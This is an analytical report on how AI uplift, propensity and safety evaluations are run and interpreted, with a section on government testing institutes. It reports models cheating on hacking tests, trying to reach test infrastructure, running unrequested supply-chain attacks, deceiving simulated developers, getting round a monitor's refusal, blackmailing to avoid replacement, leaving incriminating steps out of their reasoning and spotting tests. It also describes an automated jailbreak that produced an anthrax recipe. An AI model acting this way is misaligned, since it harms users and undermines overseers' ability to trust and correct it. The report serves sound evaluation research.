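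The trial may have found no significant difference on its main endpoint because it had low power, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. But low power doesn't explain why about 95 percent of the participants with models failed to complete the core sequence. Model errors that novices couldn't spot seem a better explanation for that failure than a lack of tacit skill alone.

### Larger effects in planning and persuasion

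Anthropic found a larger effect when the whole task was done on a computer. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had internet access, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent (±13), people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (±11), and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (±13).

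Anthropic therefore put the uplift from Claude Opus 4 at 2.53 times, just below the 2.8 times it considered acceptable and well below the 5 times it associated with significant extra risk. The groups were too small to support such a fine distinction. Combining the ends of the two ranges gives ratios from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12), which includes both cut-offs. The fivefold cut-off also could not have been reached, because with the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

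All the participants' plans, even the better ones, contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. The planning trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both found gains of about two to three times or more on text-based work, while the laboratory trial found a much less certain gain of 1.42 times per task. The studies used different participants and measures, but the pattern suggests most of the uplift from mid-2025 models came before laboratory work began.

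Persuasion can be tested without a laboratory, because it happens in the conversation itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four registered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

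The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1) and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

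Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models were probably more persuasive than human debaters because they wrote more and replied faster. The models wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

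These experiments compare AI persuaders with human ones. They don't test people with AI against people without it, so they show whether a campaign could replace its human persuaders but not how much a skilled persuader would gain from using a model. The participants were also paid survey-takers who had agreed to a conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few targets of a real campaign would agree to talk for that long.

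The results also depended on when effects were measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the opinion experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A trial that ended with the conversation would have correctly measured influence on that day's donation but greatly overstated the lasting change in opinion.

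### Software developers and the disappearing control group

METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, which used data from February to June 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. Developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The result surprised many people, but it applied to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well.

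METR began a follow-up that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The raw estimates in its February 2026 update, METR (2026), suggest that AI sped developers up, whereas the first trial found that it slowed them down. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable for a more basic reason.

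Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so the true benefit was probably larger than the raw figures. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Working time also became harder to measure, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy.

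METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but calls this trial method "now unreliable". The direction of the change is more credible than any estimate of its size. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but would be less realistic than having them work on their own projects.

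Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had people judge pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. daily.dev's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists poor code quality, damage to other code and failure at the core task among the reasons.

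METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers doesn't explain the gap. But the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, and METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on their ability. The result is mainly a reason not to treat a test score as the share of real work that a model can finish. It matters less for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs an exploit to work but has little reason to care whether its code is easy to maintain.

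### Slow trials and fast releases

Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025, finished the laboratory work on 22 August and published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the start. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 during the final weeks. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Claude Opus 4, the company's strongest model when the trial began, therefore had three successors by the time the results came out, about one every three months since its release in May.

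If the time horizons of leading models double every four months, they quadruple in eight. The four-month figure comes from software tasks, and models' help with laboratory work may improve more slowly. The trial can't show whether it does, because it measured only one period.

Shortening the participants' work wouldn't necessarily speed up the results, as the table shows.

| Trial | Participants' time | Newest models | First results |
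|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons planning | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025, with the model's system card |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 8 weeks | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | February 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a computer | Up to 13 hours per task | Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion | About 14 minutes per conversation on policy | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | June 2026 |

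Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from 2026 and published within about four months of Claude Opus 4.6's release. All three biology trials used models from 2025. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, more than a year after the release of the newest model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Anthropic avoided the delay by running its planning trial before release, but the model may still be changing at that stage. The Claude Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. An eight-week laboratory trial before every release would take up most of the three months between models, even if the analysis took no time.

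A slow trial can still inform a release decision if it finds a large effect, because later models are usually at least as capable and the finding will probably hold for them too. A finding of little or no effect goes out of date much faster, but it is the one developers would most like to rely on when they want to release a model without extra safeguards. They can also add safeguards first and relax them if a trial later supports it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. The report calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks poor policies and waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

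Repeating the same laboratory tasks with several generations of models could also make written tests more useful, by showing whether novices' success rises with the models' written scores. Hong and colleagues' trial provides the first data point. Their step-by-step records would help in comparing it with the next trial, because partial progress is informative even when almost nobody finishes.

Anyone repeating such a trial would have to decide what counts as ordinary tools. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines so that their control group would not use AI, and Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Against that baseline, it measured uplift of 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people could already use, Claude Opus 4 added a factor of only about 1.65. A developer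 that always compared a new model with its predecessor might find each step acceptable, even though three steps of that size would multiply uplift by about 4.5.

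## Tests of what models tend to do

In an uplift trial, a person decides what to do with a model's help. Companies now also let models work for long stretches with little supervision, so propensity evaluations matter more. These evaluations are less developed than capability tests, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent".

### From a scenario to a rate

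A tester writes a scenario that gives the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave. The model goes through the scenario many times, a grader labels each run, and the misbehaviour rate is the share of runs with misbehaviour. The grader is usually another language model with written criteria, because people can't read thousands of long transcripts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a suite of hacking exercises, and planted a second flag in a part of the test software that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag took considerable effort, so a model was unlikely to do it by accident. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden software in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 percent of runs.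 Because OpenAI chose problems that the models would nearly always fail and switched off the usual safeguards, the 55.4 percent is not an estimate of how often Sol makes such attacks in ordinary use.

The rate depends heavily on what the grader counts. In another of OpenAI's tests, each run begins just after a safety monitor has refused a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs, nearly always by just repeating a similar command. A grader that counted only the runs in which Sol exploited a gap in the monitor's set-up would have reported 0.3 percent.

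Grader errors matter more as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the clean runs. The grader will flag about 58 runs, about 50 of them wrongly. The reported rate would be nearly six times the true one, even though the grader is right about more than 99 percent of the runs.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect results. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent. When the prompt included a written policy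 on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 percent. The policy thus reduced Sol's rate from about 5.5 times Astra's to about 2.7 times. Customers get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is probably closer to what they will see.

A tester would need to know how common each situation is in real use to turn such results into an overall rate of misbehaviour. That rate is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the rate of misbehaviour in one kind of situation and each w is that situation's share of all use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of tasks with unclear limits and 0.5 percent of tasks with clear limits. The overall rate is about 0.6 percent if 1 percent of real tasks have unclear limits, and more than 5 percent if half of them do.

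Nobody has an agreed list of the situations models encounter or of how common each one is. Most conversations are private, and a bank, a student and an AI laboratory use the same model in different ways. People also hand over longer and riskier tasks as models improve, so last year's frequencies may not apply to next year's model. The situations of greatest concern may never have occurred.

### Cheating on AISI's hacking tasks

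AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) studied models in existing capability tests. These tests include hacking tasks that limit how a model may get the flag, which already gave models an opportunity to cheat. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't use the word to imply an intention to deceive.

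An automated monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. It may still have missed cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. All five models attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives 475 runs for each model. We calculated the margins in the table ourselves, treating the runs as independent.

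| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95 percent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suggests that the details of training matter more. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are weak evidence for it.

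The headline rate combines acts of very different seriousness. Some models looked up solutions on the internet, while others attacked systems that weren't the target. In the most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker security.

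AISI also checked whether simpler methods, such as questioning the models or reading their written reasoning, would have caught the cheating. When questioned, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cheating cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 percent. Relying on either method alone would have produced much lower measured rates of cheating.

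The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found agents cheating on its evaluations, and has built a tool to search its old transcripts for more cases.

### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

AISI designed its next test around recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The model faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by mistake. But the model can't reach any real network, because other language models write all of its tools' responses. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, which harm a program's users by corrupting software that the program depends on.

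GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks. While carrying them out, Astra deceived simulated software developers and argued against correct security reviews. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual classifiers.

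OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's account, gives a lower rate for Astra, 12 percent (60 of 499 runs). AISI was still doing follow-up experiments then, so the two rates may come from different versions of the test. They may also measure different things.

According to the same card, the instructions in those 499 runs didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI made the limits more explicit, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, a thirtyfold drop. Clear instructions therefore seem to prevent most of this behaviour. But 2 in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 percent, which would be high for an agent that does thousands of such tasks.

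Astra often asked the user for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of the attacks. The test is therefore a better guide to unattended agents than to supervised ones.

AISI's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's planted-flag test. Both tests gave a model a hard hacking problem and a chance to attack something out of bounds, but Sol did far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test and better in AISI's, so neither test alone could have settled which model is safer. One possible reason for the difference is that AISI's 29.2 percent counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model might try and fail. But Help Net Security also quotes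 AISI as finding a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general by Astra. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and what the model learned may have carried over more easily to a planted flag than to an open-source project on the internet.

### What zero failures can rule out

Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test raises the question of how much a tester can conclude from seeing no failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't exclude at the usual confidence:

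p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent is still possible. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Apollo Research's 20,000 clean runs with the explanatory prompt are still consistent with up to 150 failures per million. A tester would need about three million clean runs to lower that limit to one in a million.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of real ones and that the grader catches every failure. A thousand runs of one scenario put a bound on the failure rate only in that scenario, and a model that behaves perfectly there may fail often in another. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

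Testers can make failures more common by choosing harsher situations, as OpenAI did with its near-impossible problems. This makes it much easier to compare two models or to see whether a change in training worked, but the results no longer estimate how often failures occur in real use. Sampling ordinary situations can provide that estimate, but it is likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing one.

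For many kinds of misbehaviour, a few thousand minor cases per million may be tolerable, but even one successful attack on a hospital's network would not be. The most harmful acts are probably among the rarest, so propensity tests measure their frequency least precisely, although these are the acts for which developers most need precise estimates.

### Evaluation awareness

More runs don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might behave better because it expects a grader to read the transcript, or more recklessly because it thinks the victims are imaginary. AISI says this is the main limitation of its Astra result. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the 29.2 percent figure is much weaker evidence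 of how it would behave on real networks.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also cause real harm. Anthropic disclosed incidents in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In an OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Awareness can therefore grow during training, and a finished model may recognise a test that an earlier version did not. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

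Another method is to show a model transcripts of tests and real conversations and ask it which are tests. The baseline is the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real traffic as tests and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. This shows that the evaluations contain clues that they are tests, but not that a model will use those clues while it works.

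Neither method detects awareness that a model doesn't express. Researchers can look for it in a model's internal signals. Failure First's unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview puts the rate of such unspoken awareness at about 29 percent, though this second-hand figure deserves some caution. Researchers can learn more by suppressing the signal and seeing whether behaviour changes. Anthropic reportedly did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misalignment on existing tests. With the signal partly suppressed, the misalignment rate was roughly 8 percent. Some of the increase may have been a side effect of altering the model's internals, but the original result of zero was clearly not safe to rely on.

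Models may find more clues in a test environment than testers realise. In April 2026, AISI reported running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

OpenAI's Astra system card measures "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A narrower measure, "oversight gaming", covers cases where that reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour the test was measuring. OpenAI says evaluations with much metagaming can be treated like contaminated ones. It revised this part of the card six days after publication to stress that it had measured only what the model put into words. It also acknowledges that a monitor that reads reasoning can't establish cause and effect.

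Apollo Research's findings in the card cast more doubt on the results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting Apollo reports, and in 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the lower of these settings was 27.7 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that conclusion. Because Astra often suspects a test, 17 failures in 10,000 runs, a very precise result by the usual formula, may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

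### Tests built from real conversations

Testers could avoid many of these problems by using situations from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader labels the replies, and the share with a given kind of misbehaviour is the predicted rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI applies the same grader to real replies and compares the two rates.

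This supplies the missing population of situations, at least for one product over one period. It also removes most of the clues that could reveal a test to the model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. But the predictions included an improvement that the researchers made to the method after the model's release, so they were not quite forecasts.

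Predictions were typically close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction might be 15 or about 7. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Both figures cover only the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods.

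The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that responded differently. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had imitated the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the predictions much more accurate.

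The simulation also did no better on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but the planned statistical test found no advantage. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better on 8 of these. That is encouraging, since those are the cases where a developer needs a warning. But Williams and colleagues could identify these categories only after release, so a developer deciding before release wouldn't know which predictions were more reliable.

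The method has other limits. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The main study left out business customers, programming traffic and conversations with attached files. Users may also do new things with a more capable model that won't appear in old conversations.

Programming agents are harder to simulate, because the next step depends on files, networks and other tools. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks and found 34 runs with serious misalignment, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI defines serious misalignment as conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

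The measured drop in misalignment may still overstate the improvement, because the monitor judged misalignment from the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Evaluation awareness was also higher for Astra, at 9.6 percent compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had voiced any suspicion, the gap in misalignment hardly changed. This is some reassurance, but the check would miss suspicion that a model didn't voice.

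Only developers can run the best version of this test, because they hold the conversations it requires. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them, and has tried WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An outsider could use the public data to detect a large change in behaviour, but not a small one.

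### Too artificial, or a useful warning?

Critics object that many propensity tests are contrived. The best-known example is an Anthropic study in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, one of the study's researchers, describes closing off the model's other options until the harmful act was its best remaining way to reach its goal. If testers keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, the final rate of misbehavior mostly reflects their persistence. Critics include researchers at AISI, which runs such tests itself.

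Lynch replies that the model could always have accepted being replaced, so nobody forced it to do harm. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, says the team made it very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. These answers are fair if the claim is only that a model can behave this way without being told to. They don't support a claim about how often it will, and the objection is justified when readers treat the rate of harmful behavior in the test as a forecast.

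Another criticism is that pre-release tests miss the worst behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute still considers pre-release tests necessary but wants developers to rely more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. A day is very little time to find failures that develop over long tasks, so this case is stronger evidence against brief tests than against propensity tests in general.

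Most of the evidence that these tests give useful warning comes from tests based on real failures. OpenAI turned misbehaviour by its long-running agents into adversarial tests, and says that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Most evaluations lack this kind of link between test and outcome, though the evidence for it here is the company's own account. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

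Real events have made the hacking results harder to dismiss as artificial. AISI reported that in another exercise, agents with deliberately enabled internet access took unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The evidence that tests can catch failures in advance is weaker. AISI based its Astra simulation on attacks that had already happened, and it calls the discovery of new kinds of failure an urgent and open question. OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI established this only in hindsight.

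Capability tests are further ahead in most respects. They have shared suites, known human baselines and a clear rule that one verified success proves the skill. Propensity tests have no comparable rule, and two competent teams ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. But propensity predictions are easier to check, because everyday misbehaviour is common enough for a developer to count after release. OpenAI could therefore publish its prediction errors, including the 21-fold one. Nobody can check a prediction about weapons or major cyberattacks this way without waiting for the harm to occur.

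## Testing by government institutes and other outside evaluators

Developers have access to real user conversations, which make propensity tests more accurate, but they have a commercial interest in favourable results. Outside evaluators can check those results, and agreement between independent testers is one sign of engineering practice. But they can test only the systems and information that developers give them, and they have little legal power to demand more.

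### Who tests, and on what authority

The UK government launched AISI within its science department in November 2023, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that by May 2026 AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. CAISI, its US counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British sum may cover several years, but even spread over ten, it would be more than four times the US figure each year.

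AISI is not a regulator and can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 that access became uncertain. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although US bodies had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them.

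On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

CAISI belongs to NIST and also tests under voluntary agreements. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under a White House cybersecurity framework, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release but doesn't plan to publish the details. Critics object that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that there is little to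 hide yet, because the science is immature, and that a government has good reason to keep offensive cyber work private.

Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, since publication would contaminate them, but secrecy is harder to justify for pass marks and error rates, which outsiders need to judge a test. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was also unclear which testing standards the US centre would use.

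DualChem, the centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, has 600 private chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

METR and Apollo Research are private organisations with no official powers, so they need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. METR needed this consent for its study inside Anthropic in 2026.

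The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to creating a duty. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't spell out what is appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so.

Outside evaluators can test a model without permission if its weights are public. In July 2026 AISI reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model may therefore appear in a model that anyone can download within about half a year. Testing a closed model early gives defenders some of that time to prepare.

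### From access to report

Evaluators first choose which model to test. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. For the next step, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and draft the structure of their report before they start work on the model. Preregistration saves time when access to the model is brief and makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the scores.

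The developer then provides access, often to a version that the public will never use. AISI can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Evaluators start with small runs to find faults in their software and compare the first scores with the developer's. A large difference may mean the model is running in a degraded state. After the full runs, they read transcripts, especially of failures, to see whether the model lacked the skill or misunderstood the instructions.

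AISI also tests the safeguards. The Indian Express describes a session in which four experts asked a chatbot for instructions to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 for every 100 attempts. Every model was vulnerable even though the overall success rate was low, so totals like these can be misleading.

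An evaluator may publish its findings well after the developer has seen them. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Since AISI's findings aren't binding, the developer decides what to do about them.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a long sequence of steps. One range requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The range tests whether a model can find its way through a network, use what it learns in one step for the next, and recover from mistakes.

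Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) succeeded in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

If a model genuinely completes a task even once, that proves it has the capability, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cautions that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

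Ten runs are far too few to measure how often a model succeeds. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent with 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 percent with 6. Even a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to 26 percent. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent.

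As with the repeated runs of Anthropic's Firefox test, more runs would still leave only one task, in this case a single network.

The completion rate is also very sensitive to reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step would complete the attack 30 percent of the time, and one with a 98.4 percent chance would complete it 60 percent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows how a small improvement in a model could double its completion rate. Counting the steps completed would measure progress that an all-or-nothing result misses.

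The range has no active defenders. On a real corporate network, security staff may notice an intruder, cut off its access and repair the flaw. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack at each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps without being stopped only 19 percent of the time, and a 30 percent completion rate would fall to about 6 percent.

Defenders would also make retries less useful. Without defenders, an attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but on a defended network the first failure could alert the defenders. AISI's result is therefore a better guide to the danger for poorly monitored networks than for well-defended ones. Adding defenders would make the test more realistic, but the score would depend on their skill as well as the model's, so testing teams would have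 to agree on how good the defenders should be.

### Do independent testers agree?

Government institutes have tested models together several times. The UK and US institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, finding that it trailed the leading closed US models in hacking. In its joint exercise of July 2025, the international network tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to improve testing methods.

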